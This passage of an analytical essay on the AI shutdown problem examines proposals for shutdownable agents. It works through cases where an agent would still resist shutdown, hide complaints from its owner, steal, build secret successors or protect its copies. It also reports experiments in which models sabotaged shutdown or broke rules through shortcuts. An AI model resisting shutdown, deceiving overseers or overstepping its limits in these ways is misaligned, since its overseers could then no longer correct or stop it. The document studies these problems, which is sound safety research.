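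Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences never form a loop containing a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. He proves that such an agent can't be forced into a sure loss when it is certain what its choices lead to, even if it doesn't look ahead. If it looks ahead and follows his rule, it ends up only with results that were acceptable to it at the start. This also holds under uncertainty, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. An agent that works backward from its last choice doesn't need that condition, but it still needs the tie-breaking step.

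These theorems refute the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to losses, but they don't show that training would produce an agent that follows the rule.

The rule also doesn't amount to implicitly giving every option a utility number, as an ice cream example from Petersen's discussion with readers shows. Suppose someone likes pistachio better with nuts and mint better with chocolate chips. She chooses first between pistachio and mint with chips, then between pistachio with nuts and plain mint. If she has preference gaps between all the pistachio options and all the mint options, she might choose mint both times. If she were instead indifferent between pistachio and mint with chips, she would have to prefer pistachio with nuts to plain mint, so she would never choose the plain mint.

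### Trammelling

An agent could avoid every money pump and still lose its gaps in practice. A reader of Thornley's reply suggested that the Caprice rule just fills them later, one decision at a time. The name for this is *trammelling*, and a tree with two choices is enough to show it:

- **First choice:** take a short life with four paperclips, or go on to the second choice.
- **Second choice:** take a long life with five paperclips, or a short life with three.

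At the start, the agent may choose the short life with four paperclips or plan to take the long life with five, but it rules out the short life with three. If it reaches the second choice, it therefore always takes the long life, even though it has no preference between that life and the short life with three. Someone who repeatedly saw only the second choice would conclude that the agent preferred the long life.

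This matters more for Thornley than for Gustafsson, because Thornley defines reliably choosing one option over another as preferring it. Gustafsson defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options in one's mind, so on his definition an agent can reliably choose one option without preferring it. He has since developed a version of the argument for preferences defined by behavior.

Petersen replies that the agent hasn't lost any freedom it had at the start. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.

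The reply doesn't work if the second choice comes as a surprise. Suppose the agent thinks its only choice is between the short life with four paperclips and the long life with five, and it picks the long one. Someone then unexpectedly offers it the short life with three. If it never accepts an option worse than one it knowingly turned down, it has to refuse. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling but proves a limit to it.

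He sorts the options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. For an agent that satisfies POST, each class contains the lives of one length. If there are no chance events and the agent's preferences are transitive, the agent always remains free to choose among the best options from each class, so surprises never force it to favor the best long life over the best short one, or the reverse. If a surprise adds new choices but no new outcomes, trammelling doesn't occur at all.

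That limit is too weak to make an agent safe. A shutdown request may well offer a short life that isn't the best short life the agent could have had, and by then the agent may reliably choose a long life over it. Petersen concludes that the question is whether gaps disappear "in a way that matters".

### When the plan includes guarding the button

Wentworth raised a more direct objection in the discussion of Petersen's theorems. An agent that chooses freely between plans at the start may choose one that keeps the button unpressed. If it then sticks to that plan, it will actively stop people from pressing the button, and it doesn't help them that the agent could have chosen differently. In Wentworth's view, Petersen has moved all of the trammelling to the moment the agent is switched on rather than preventing it.

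Resolute choice makes this problem worse, since the habit that protects the agent from traders would also make it persist in guarding the button.

Petersen answered that freedom at the start shows that the agent doesn't mind how long it lives, so it has no reason to change the odds. He agreed that this isn't enough to make the agent shutdownable, and that other parts of Thornley's theory have to rule out manipulation. At the time, he hadn't worked out how his rule would combine with those parts.

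To see what the other parts must do, suppose the agent can choose between two plans. Each entry gives the number of paperclips and the probability that the agent lives that long.

| Plan | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 4 (50%) | 9 (50%) |
| Guard the button, then work | 3 (10%) | 8 (90%) |

If the agent has no preference between these two plans, it may choose either, and Wentworth is right to worry. A neutral agent never chooses to guard the button, because that plan yields fewer paperclips at each trajectory length, so sticking to its plan means leaving the button alone.

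So gaps between short and long lives don't answer Wentworth by themselves, and neither do Petersen's theorems. The answer depends on Neutrality.

Neutrality+ also offers a simpler defense against money pumps than resolute choice, because the agent doesn't have to remember what it turned down. The trader's schemes require the length of the agent's life to be certain. If every length always has some probability, as Thornley argues, the agent has no gaps for the trader to exploit in the choices it actually faces. Suppose the agent will make four paperclips in a short life and five in a long one, and counts a paperclip equally in both. Its score is 9. If it gave the trader a paperclip to make a long life more likely, it would have three in a short life and four in a long one, for a score of 7, so it refuses. It would also refuse to give up a paperclip to make a short life more likely.

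### Whether the agent would protect its gaps

An agent usually has a reason to keep its preferences. If it wants paperclips and someone changes it to want staples, it will make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to resist the change. Thornley admitted in an early version of his proposal that this reasoning doesn't apply where an agent lacks a preference. An agent with no preference between a short life and a long one doesn't object to later choosing the long one, so it has no reason to resist a change that makes it prefer the long one.

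Thornley called this a serious limitation and considered two remedies. The first was an argument by Tim L. Williamson that filling a gap in its preferences leads the agent to make other choices that it would now consider bad. Thornley knew only a short version of the argument and wasn't convinced. The second was to train the agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences, but he wouldn't want to rely on that training.

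Neutrality strengthens the first remedy. Suppose a neutral agent could change itself to prefer longer lives, and expects to face the choice between working and guarding the button. If it made the change, it would guard the button and make three paperclips in a short life or eight in a long one. If it stayed neutral, it would work and make four or nine. Staying neutral is better at each length, so the agent has a reason to refuse the change.

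But this reason is easily outweighed. If someone offered the agent ten extra paperclips to accept the change, it would make 13 or 18 paperclips, so it would accept. Refusing also wouldn't stop its developers from changing it by accident. If they keep training it with ordinary rewards for finishing long tasks, it could learn to prefer longer lives without choosing to.

### Two subagents that must agree

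Wentworth came to see a stable gap as central to the problem. In his exchange with Petersen, he said that a shutdownable agent must refuse to give up anything it values to get its button pressed or to keep it unpressed, while still caring what happens in each case. No ordinary expected utility maximizer behaves this way. In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024), he and Lorell proposed their own design, in which two subagents have to agree on what the system does.

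Wentworth had described such a pair of subagents in the earlier exchange. One prefers the button pressed and the other prefers it unpressed, and each cares how well things go in the case it prefers. Each can veto the other's attempts to influence the button.

The danger is that the two subagents make a deal. Suppose that on Monday the first subagent gets 1 point if somebody presses the button, and the second gets 10 if nobody does. On Tuesday the first gets 10 points for a press, and the second gets 1 for no press. If they leave the button alone, there is a 50% chance of a press each day, so each expects 5.5 points in total. If they agree to prevent a press on Monday and cause one on Tuesday, each gets 10. Neither has a reason to use its veto, so the system manipulates the button on both days.

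Petersen considered such collusion the main initial obstacle to building an agent out of subagents, but denied that a single agent with incomplete preferences has to behave like two negotiators. Another reader thought a single agent could still behave that way if it noticed that it could do better by trading one set of its preferences off against another.

The designers could prevent the deal by making each subagent plan as if its own state of the button were certain, much as causal indifference does with its two hypothetical worlds. The first subagent would then expect 11 points over the two days regardless of the odds, so it would gain nothing from the deal.

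But the subagents would now disagree about what will happen. Wentworth and Lorell noted that members of any committee can bet with each other when their beliefs differ. The first subagent would give up anything it could get if the button isn't pressed for a small gain if it is, and the second would do the opposite. Designers would have to make sure that no bet the two could agree on would harm the system's users.

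## When a neutral agent would still resist shutdown or act badly

A neutral agent never gives anything up to change the time of its shutdown. This prevents it from resisting only when resisting would make it worse off, a condition called ReSIC. Thornley thinks this condition almost always holds, but he describes several cases where it fails, and others where the agent allows shutdown but still does harm. Readers of his essays have added more cases. All of them assume that the agent has become neutral and stayed neutral.

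### Blocking the button by accident

Suppose the paperclip agent builds a factory, and the best site happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Building there stops anyone from reaching the button, even though the agent has used no resources to resist shutdown. Any other site would give it fewer paperclips, whether it runs for a short time or a long time. Every way of allowing shutdown is therefore worse for the agent than building on the button, so ReSIC fails.

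Thornley replies that the agent isn't trying to block anything. If the button had been somewhere else, the agent would have left it alone. People therefore need several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance.

Having several shutdown buttons works if the blockages are independent. An agent with a 10% chance of blocking each of five buttons then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of blocking all five. But if every button sends its signal through the same network, and the agent has a 10% chance of clogging that network with its own traffic, the chance of losing all five is at least 10%.

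Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a harder case in the comments on an earlier version of Thornley's proposal. Deceiving people often helps an agent with its task, and avoiding shutdown can be a side effect. Suppose an agent that sells insurance can hide complaints from its owner, which raises its sales from 10 to 11 if it runs for a short time and from 20 to 22 if it runs for a long time. A neutral agent hides them. The owner would have shut the agent down if she had read the complaints, and extra buttons don't help, because without seeing the complaints she has no reason to press any of them.

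Another reader imagined a very persuasive model choosing between two sentences that help equally with its task, one of which also makes the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. Thornley answers that the agent has no preference between them and picks at random, so it doesn't reliably delay shutdown. But exact ties are probably rare. If the sentence that discourages shutdown also helps slightly more with the task, the agent will use it every time. The Qwen model that Cullen and colleagues trained showed roughly this pattern on their control prompts.

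A weak trained aversion to resisting would break exact ties in the right direction, but it wouldn't outweigh a larger gain from flattery.

A neutral agent also won't repair a broken shutdown button, since the repair takes time and only affects when it shuts down. Thornley expects designers to need separate training for this, and argues that mistakes in that training would matter less than in an ordinary agent. Suppose a real repair means connecting ten wires, but the agent has learned to be satisfied after connecting nine. An agent that maximizes money has a strong reason to stop at nine, because a broken button keeps it running. A neutral agent doesn't have that reason. But Thornley assumes that the fake repair takes as much work as the real one. Connecting nine wires takes less work than connecting ten, so the neutral agent would probably stop at nine too, although a smaller incentive would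 persuade it to finish.

### New agents and old copies

Neutrality covers only the agent's own shutdown, so other agents it creates might resist theirs. Thornley conceded in a later comment that POST alone does not rule this out. The agent will create other agents if doing so looks good enough at every possible length of its life.

His main reply is that the easiest way to make a new agent is to copy the old one, which only requires copying a long list of numbers, and the copy will be neutral too. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, the first agent would probably have to train it, and would then have trouble getting it to do what the first agent wants. People can also watch for this kind of training more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

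The reply is convincing for agents built from scratch, but an agent can also get help from existing models, which need not be neutral. It could rent another company's model or download a free one and give it instructions in plain English. Designers would have to control which models the agent can use as well as what it can train.

A neutral agent may still prevent its copy's shutdown, because each is neutral only about its own shutdown signal. Suppose agent A can give up one paperclip to keep people from shutting down its copy, B, which would then quickly make ten more. The table shows how many paperclips the two of them make.

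| A's choice | Short life for A | Long life for A |
|---|---|---|
| Leave B alone | 5 | 9 |
| Protect B | 14 | 18 |

A neutral A protects B because doing so is better at both lengths, and B has the same reason to protect A. The two agents may therefore be hard to stop together, even though neither resists its own shutdown.

A reader of Thornley's earlier version described a similar case in which two agents pay each other to resist shutdown. Thornley replied that neither would give anything up to hide the arrangement, so people could notice it and shut one agent down. The other would then lose its payment and stop resisting. This reply assumes that people can shut down the first agent while the second is protecting it.

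A single signal that stops A and all its copies would be a better remedy. B would then run exactly as long as A, so protecting B would only change the odds of A's own trajectory-lengths, and a neutral A wouldn't give up any paperclips to change those odds. Developers would have to keep track of every copy, and the remedy wouldn't cover rented models.

The payment could also come from someone who isn't neutral. In Thornley's original example of allowing or resisting shutdown, resisting leaves the agent one paperclip worse off at each length. If a rival offers more than one paperclip for resisting, resisting becomes better at both lengths, so a neutral agent reliably resists, and the rival has a strong reason to keep the deal secret. Thornley lists such deals among the open problems and says that other agents might be able to manipulate neutral ones very cheaply.

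Thornley also suggested training the agent not to care what happens after its own shutdown. Such an agent would have little reason to prefer an unstoppable successor to a stoppable one, because the two behave differently only once people want to stop the successor, and by then people will probably have shut down the first agent. But people want many tasks to have lasting results, and such an agent would have no reason to care if a bridge it designed collapsed a week after its shutdown.

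### When survival is good news

ReSIC can also fail because of what the agent would learn by surviving. In Thornley's variant of the original example, an agent that resists and is still running at the second step takes this as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects to make ten paperclips at that step instead of the original two.

| Choice | Life of one step | Life of two steps |
|---|---|---|
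| Allow | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) |
| Resist | 0 (10%) | 10 (90%) |

Allowing shutdown is better if the life is short and resisting is better if it is long, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Neutrality+ settles it in favor of resisting if a paperclip counts equally at both lengths, because allowing then scores 4 and resisting scores 10.

But evidence alone can't usually make resisting look this good. Suppose an agent allows shutdown but is left running, learns nothing about its abilities, and expects to make two paperclips at the second step. Over 100 equally likely cases, that comes to 200 paperclips. Resistance works in 90 of those cases. Even if all 200 paperclips came from those 90, the average would be only 2.2, less than the 3 the agent gets in a long life by allowing shutdown. Resisting would then be worse at both lengths. To score more than 4, resisting would have to work in fewer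 than 50 of the 100 cases.

So survival is the best news when resistance was unlikely to work. This supports one of Thornley's replies, that surviving after a feeble attempt is stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one. He adds a third option:

| Choice | Life of one step | Life of two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Resist with many resources | 0 (10%) | 10 (90%) |
| Resist with few resources | 0 (89.99%) | 11 (10.01%) |

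A neutral agent prefers the feeble attempt, which is just as good in a short life and better in a long one. The attempt raises the agent's chance of surviving from 10% to only 10.01%.

Thornley's original numbers are still possible if the agent thinks people leave only weak agents running. Surviving after allowing shutdown would then be evidence that it is weak, and resisting would let it avoid that evidence. In another reply, Thornley assumes the opposite, expecting an agent that survives after allowing shutdown to conclude that people will let it pursue its goals. He expects this to matter more, because agents will be less certain about people than about their own power. Allowing shutdown would outscore resisting in the first table only if the long life after allowing were worth more than 9 paperclips, up from 3.

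Which assumption is right depends on why people leave agents on. For agents that allow shutdown, survival is a good sign if a company keeps its most profitable agents running, because the survivors are likely to be profitable. It is a bad sign if an inspector switches off any agent that seems too capable, because the survivors are likely to be less capable.

Thornley adds that all this evidence matters less as the agent becomes more certain of its abilities and of how people behave, while the resources it would use up by resisting are always a reason not to resist. People can also make resistance less attractive, for example by pledging not to trade with agents that resist.

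Greenblatt's main counterexample has the same structure. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run can build a successor openly or in secret. Suppose secrecy takes one paperclip's worth of effort. If the agent finishes the successor and people leave it alone, the successor will make 100 paperclips. But if people know about the successor, they will fight it, and it will make only 40.

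| Choice | People stop the agent early | The agent finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Build openly | 1 | 41 |
| Build in secret | 0 | 100 |

Building openly would probably get the agent shut down. Neutrality+ ignores this and, with equal weights, favors secrecy by 100 to 42.

Thornley replied that if people watch the agent build a successor and don't shut it down, they are probably willing to cooperate. They might then leave the successor alone, so building openly would give 101 paperclips if the agent finishes, and would be better at both lengths. Greenblatt thought it was unclear why people would fail to shut down an agent that was behaving so badly. They might have decided to let it continue, or the button might have broken. If it had broken, they would still fight the successor. Greenblatt called his example a worst case, but it shows that a neutral agent may have a reason to hide things whenever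 people could fight its work without shutting it down.

### Managing the news

Agents that receive compensation for shutdown can gain by arranging to have the button pressed after bad news. Neutral agents can also influence whether shutdown follows good or bad news. In Thornley's example, an agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps, and what happens next depends on a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the agent runs for a third step and earns nothing more. If it lands heads, people will probably shut the agent down after the second step, but if they don't, it earns another $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads.

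| Result | Total earned | Chance without the robot | Chance with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, two steps | $2 | 40% | 10% |
| Heads, three steps | $5 | 10% | 40% |
| Tails, three steps | $2 | 50% | 50% |

A two-step life is worth $2 with or without the robot. For a three-step life, the expected totals are:

- Without the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.5
- With the robot: (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 ≈ 3.33

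Building the robot is as good as not building it at one length of life and better at the other, so a neutral agent reliably builds it. The robot moves cases of heads from the shorter life to the longer one, where they raise the average, but it doesn't make heads more likely overall.

The agent has to build the robot before the toss, because once the coin has landed heads, a three-step life brings the same $3 however likely it is, and the agent won't give up a dollar to make one more likely. Managing the news therefore requires the agent to bind itself in advance, which Thornley expects to use up resources. If the agent builds the robot and it costs $1, a two-step life is worth $1 and a three-step life $2.33. With equal weights, building scores 3.33 and not building scores 4.5, so the agent doesn't build.

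The price matters more here than in ordinary cases of resistance, where losing a thousandth of a paperclip is enough to deter a neutral agent. The robot adds 83 cents to the longer life, but its price is deducted from both lives, so the agent will pay up to about 42 cents. If the prize after heads were $300, it would pay up to about $42. Designers would have to raise the price of such arrangements as the agent's projects grew, which is similar to the problem they had with fixed payments for shutdown.

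Thornley's next reply is that the agent will choose the cheapest route, which will probably be easy to see. Suppose it can build the robot secretly for $1 or openly for 50 cents, and building openly gives people a 99% chance of shutting it down at once. A neutral agent prefers the open route, because it is at least as good at every length and better at the longer ones. (With equal weights it would build neither robot, since even 50 cents is too much.)

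This depends on secrecy taking more effort than openness. Hiding a robot does take effort, but a commitment could be one line in a long program, or an instruction to another agent, and could go unnoticed without any attempt to conceal it.

If the commitment that takes the fewest resources is a quiet one, Thornley expects it to be fairly harmless. The agent would do best to shut itself down immediately after all but the very best news. In the coin example, if it could switch itself off right after tails, every three-step life would follow heads and be worth $5, and the robot could not improve on that. This is safer than resisting shutdown, but an agent that quits whenever its results are merely good is not very useful and could leave a dangerous job half done.

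The coin toss also gives the agent a reason to change its own preferences, since becoming an agent that resists after heads would have the same effect as the robot. Thornley acknowledges this and gives similar replies: such changes are likely to be difficult and take a lot of resources, and the easiest way to make them is likely to be visible. This incentive still weakens the argument that a neutral agent will protect its neutrality, because that argument works when the change would leave the agent worse off at each length, and here the change can leave it better off at one.

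### Stealing and getting caught

Neutral agents can also behave recklessly, because they ignore the danger that their actions will get them shut down. In Thornley's example, an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance and can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. It steals, even though stealing will almost certainly get it shut down before the second step, when it would have earned another $100.

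| Choice | Life of one step | Life of two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (1%) | $101 (99%) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (99%) | $102 (1%) | $3 |

Stealing brings in a dollar more at each length, so a neutral agent steals. Its user loses $97 on average as a result, and the theft also harms the victim.

In the earlier version, Thornley argued that any agent that reliably allows shutdown must be reckless in this way. Suppose people are about to shut the agent down. It can concentrate on its work, make $2 and almost certainly be shut down, or it can disable the button and make only $1. A shutdownable agent has to take the $2 and leave the button alone. A choice between stealing and working can offer the same amounts and probabilities, so if the agent cares only about the money and when it comes, it must also choose to steal.

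That argument is valid, but the agent might treat the two cases differently because it dislikes theft. Thornley proposes to fix the problem by shutting the agent down, which it allows, and retraining it to count stealing against an outcome. If stealing is now worth 0 in a short life and 100 in a long one, working is better at both lengths, so the agent works, and it still leaves the button alone.

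Thornley sees this as a partial answer to the common AI safety worry that developers have to get an agent's goals right on the first critical try, because a badly designed agent won't let them try again. Under his proposal, they only have to get POST right the first time.

This is an advantage over an agent that steals and then resists shutdown. But he goes too far in saying that developers could remove all the bad effects of recklessness through repeated retraining. They can return stolen money, but they can't recall private records that the agent has published or a virus it has released. Someone also has to notice each kind of harm before training the agent to avoid it, and until then the threat of shutdown won't deter the agent.

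Penalties other than shutdown can still deter a neutral agent from stealing. If the bank takes back the $2 before anyone shuts the agent down, stealing gives it nothing in a short life and $100 in a long one, so it prefers to work.

Neutrality+ also allows a worse kind of recklessness, in which the agent chooses an action for its payoff in a long life that the action itself makes extremely unlikely. Suppose honest work earns $10 in a short life and $110 in a long one. A scam earns $9 in a short life and $500 in a long one, but leaves the agent only a one-in-a-million chance of the long life. If the agent weights the two lengths equally, regardless of their probability, honest work scores 120 and the scam scores 509, so the agent prefers the scam.

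Greenblatt objected that a neutral agent's behavior would depend on what it expects in bizarre situations that would never come up in training, such as people leaving it on after it has done something outrageous. Thornley answered that agents that maximize expected utility also have to consider unlikely situations, and that both kinds of agent can use rules of thumb. But an ordinary agent values $500 in a one-in-a-million situation at a twentieth of a cent. The neutral agent counts the full $500, so a bad guess about a nearly impossible situation can decide what it does. Designers could give long lives less weight, but the agent would then neglect long projects even when nobody was likely to shut it down.

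### What counts as shutdown

A neutral agent still needs a reason to avoid accidents, or it would walk in front of cars. Thornley supplies one by defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. Suppose a robot that collects trash knows the signal will come after four steps. If it crosses a busy road now, it has a 50% chance of collecting one unit of trash at every step and a 50% chance of being hit by a car and collecting nothing. If it waits for the road to clear, it loses one step and collects three units. All these outcomes have the same length because the signal always comes after four steps. Crossing now yields only two units on average, so the robot waits.

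The robot has the same reason to resist anything else that stops it. If the signal fails and the owner comes to pull the plug, she is an obstacle, like the car. The robot would collect more trash in a life of the same length by keeping her away, and Neutrality permits this. Designers could count loss of power as shutdown too, but then the robot wouldn't give anything up to protect its own power supply, even from a flood.

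One reader of the earlier version thought the hard part of the problem was making the agent unconcerned about shutdown while it still cares about every obstacle that resembles shutdown. Thornley replied that incomplete preferences allow this combination. They do, but the agent also has to distinguish shutdown from other obstacles the way people would.

A neutral agent may not have learned the concept of shutdown that its designers had in mind. A comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* questions whether an AI would have a concept like "shutdown button". A reader of Thornley's earlier version argued that an agent trained on questions containing the word "shutdown" might learn only how to answer such questions. That agent could answer them all correctly and still cut the wire to the button.

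Thornley replied that designers should train the agent on as wide a range of actions affecting shutdown as possible, so that it encounters few unfamiliar ones in use. The agent could still learn the wrong rule. In Thornley's training plan, the agent receives a notice one step before shutdown, and it might learn to be neutral about when it receives the notice rather than about when it is shut down. It would then behave perfectly in training but resist anyone who tried to shut it down without the notice. Testers could check for this by arranging to shut the agent down in ways it had never encountered in training and seeing whether it gave anything up to prevent the shutdown.

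## Whether the incentive is as strong in practice as the theorems suggest

The shutdown theorems describe an agent that already prefers one state of its off button to the other. Thorstad makes the best case for doubting that they describe real systems. He argues that the theorems leave out the request to stop, and that this request can change both what the agent believes and what it values.

### What a request changes

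When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than not, but he drops it when told to. So he has an unconditional preference for eating it and a different preference conditional on being told to drop it. Thornley's First Theorem uses only unconditional preferences, because nobody in Thornley's model speaks to the agent before it decides whether to interfere with the button.

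Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from continuing and 6 from shutting down. If it concludes from the request that continuing has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster worth −100, continuing is now worth (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 100) = −1, and the agent prefers to shut down. After the request, interfering with the button also means defying an order, which the agent may care about.

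Both changes require an agent that cares what people want. A request to shut down the paperclip agent over the wage money is no evidence that continuing would produce fewer paperclips, and an agent that values only paperclips loses nothing by defying the request.

Thorstad replies that defenders of the theorems have to argue for such an indifferent agent and can't just assume it. Thornley argued that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". Similarly, he argues, an agent could fall well short of Thornley's standard and still refuse to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

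Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behavior in training. If a reward function favors shutdown in some new situation, swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a function that fits the training just as well but leads a patient agent to avoid shutdown. If there are many such states, most of the possible reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers that training does teach agents something about new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake just because she has never seen one. This seems right, so the strength of the incentive depends a lot on how much experience of stop requests the training includes.

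Thorstad's case is strongest for requests that have already arrived. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for continuing if nobody has asked it to stop, 6 for shutting down on request and −50 for ignoring a request. It always obeys, but each request leaves it 4 points worse off than if nobody had asked. It therefore has a reason to prevent requests, perhaps by keeping bad news from its owner. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem rules this out, but respect for orders isn't enough to guarantee that the agent won't do it, so the agent also needs a reason to want to hear them.

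### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with such a reason, a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. Like Nayebi's assistant, the robot can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve or stop the action.

Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and she knows which.

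- Act: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Waiting is best because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could do good or harm. This gives the robot a positive reason to keep its switch working, whereas a compensated agent is indifferent to its button.

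The robot has this reason only if the person's choice carries information. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. If she pressed at random but the action were good on average, the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast being switched off by a person with being switched off by lightning, from which the robot learns nothing about its plan.

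The robot also has to be unsure to gain from waiting for an answer. If it is 99% confident that the action is worth 10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so it gains only 0.2 by waiting. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing, and any chance of a mistaken answer is a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always wait, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

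### When the answer may be wrong

A small chance of a wrong answer can remove an AI's incentive to ask a person before acting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant called Rob who is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If the answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being wrong, Rob does better to book without asking. It could be wrong because Rob mishears it, Alice lies, or she is mistaken about what she wants.

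The same calculation works for the two-outcome game. Write *G* for the expected gain from the good cases and *L* for the expected loss from the bad ones. The robot stops waiting when the chance of a wrong answer is above

min(*G*, *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | *G* | *L* | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
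| 99.9% | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

A robot that stops waiting switches itself off in the first row, which is harmless, but acts without asking in the other two. So the robot is most likely to bypass the person when it is confident, and nothing in the model guarantees that its confidence is justified.

Because designers couldn't write down the right goal, they wanted an agent that defers to people. This approach has a serious problem because, as Neth points out, they now have to give the agent the right starting beliefs about what people want, which may be just as hard.

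Rob could also listen to Alice without deferring to her. At an error rate of 2%, it gains nothing from her answer because it will book the hotel whatever she says. Some agents wouldn't want to listen at all. The standard proof that information is never harmful assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth notes that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it, and that real systems can only approximate correct updating.

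Benavoli and colleagues argue that people have no incentive to deceive an AI designed to satisfy their preferences, but they accept that deception may arise when several people and AIs are involved. Their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, which are enough to produce Neth's result.

Even a person who makes no mistakes may not know something the agent knows. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the agent knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version she has. If the agent always asks before running the code, a user with the old system does best to refuse, because new code would crash it. She then also refuses old code that would have worked. If old code does little harm on the new system, the agent can do better by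 running old code without asking and asking only about new code.

The off-switch game shows that resistance to shutdown isn't inevitable, but it assumes a robot that wants what is best for the person. Researchers can test whether existing language models give people's instructions as much weight as that robot does.

### Interrupted mathematics problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the research group Palisade gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, a notice warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

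The models had a task and no reason to put shutdown first, so the high rates aren't very surprising. The researchers also tried telling the models to allow the shutdown. The table adds Palisade's first trials of o3, with figures from *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), and a similar test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that the Chinese organization Fangcun AI published in October 2026, with figures from Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*.

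| Model | Resistance when only warned | Resistance when told to allow shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| o3, first trials | 79% | 7% |
| o3, later trials | 88–95% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 88–95% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 88–95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% | 2.56% |

Grok 4 still resisted shutdown in 67% of runs when the instruction made clear that shutdown took priority over the current task. The rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

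Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested three models with clearer instructions, which said that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. As Thorstad reports, this eliminated the resistance, even when the researchers added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable one. When the researchers instead kept the original wording but asked for the shutdown only after the model had finished the problems, all three models complied every time.

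Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction came first. Another explanation fits equally well. A model that gives 10 points to finishing the problems and 20 to obeying an explicit order about shutdown would resist when it got only a warning and comply when it got an order, without ever being confused. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it counts against a strong desire to stay on for its own sake, because a model with that desire should have resisted after finishing its work too.

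Models could still have a weaker desire to keep running. Palisade found that they resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, which we wouldn't expect if they only wanted to finish the problems. But that wording may just have made the situation seem more dramatic, or more like a puzzle to solve.

Whether a model resists to survive or to finish its work makes little difference to the theory, since either gives it a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, but it matters more for the remedy. Another sentence in the prompt can override a goal that came from the prompt, but a goal acquired in training might be harder to override. Explicit instructions don't always override even a task in the prompt. Rzeczpospolita reports that in another of Fangcun AI's tests, DeepSeek freed up memory by stopping a program that another agent was running, although its instructions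 said to leave the program alone.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from Schlatter and colleagues' results: the task involved no serious harm, it was a single study, one model caused most of the trouble, and clearer instructions reduced it. The DeepSeek result weakens the second and third, because it shows the same pattern in a newer model from another company. The first still holds, because a model that carries on with mathematics problems may well stop if someone tells it that people will die.

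### Ordinary work with a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed the tests in *Instrumental Choices* to be more like ordinary office work than a sudden shutdown notice in the middle of a quiz. They gave ten models seven jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In some jobs the shortcut meant interfering with controls that would end a training run or retire the machine the model was using. In others it meant something unrelated to shutdown, such as taking money from another team's budget.

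The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The researchers also varied the rules and the usefulness of the shortcut:

| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |
| Allowed and useful | 8.1% |
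| Allowed but useless | 0.5% |

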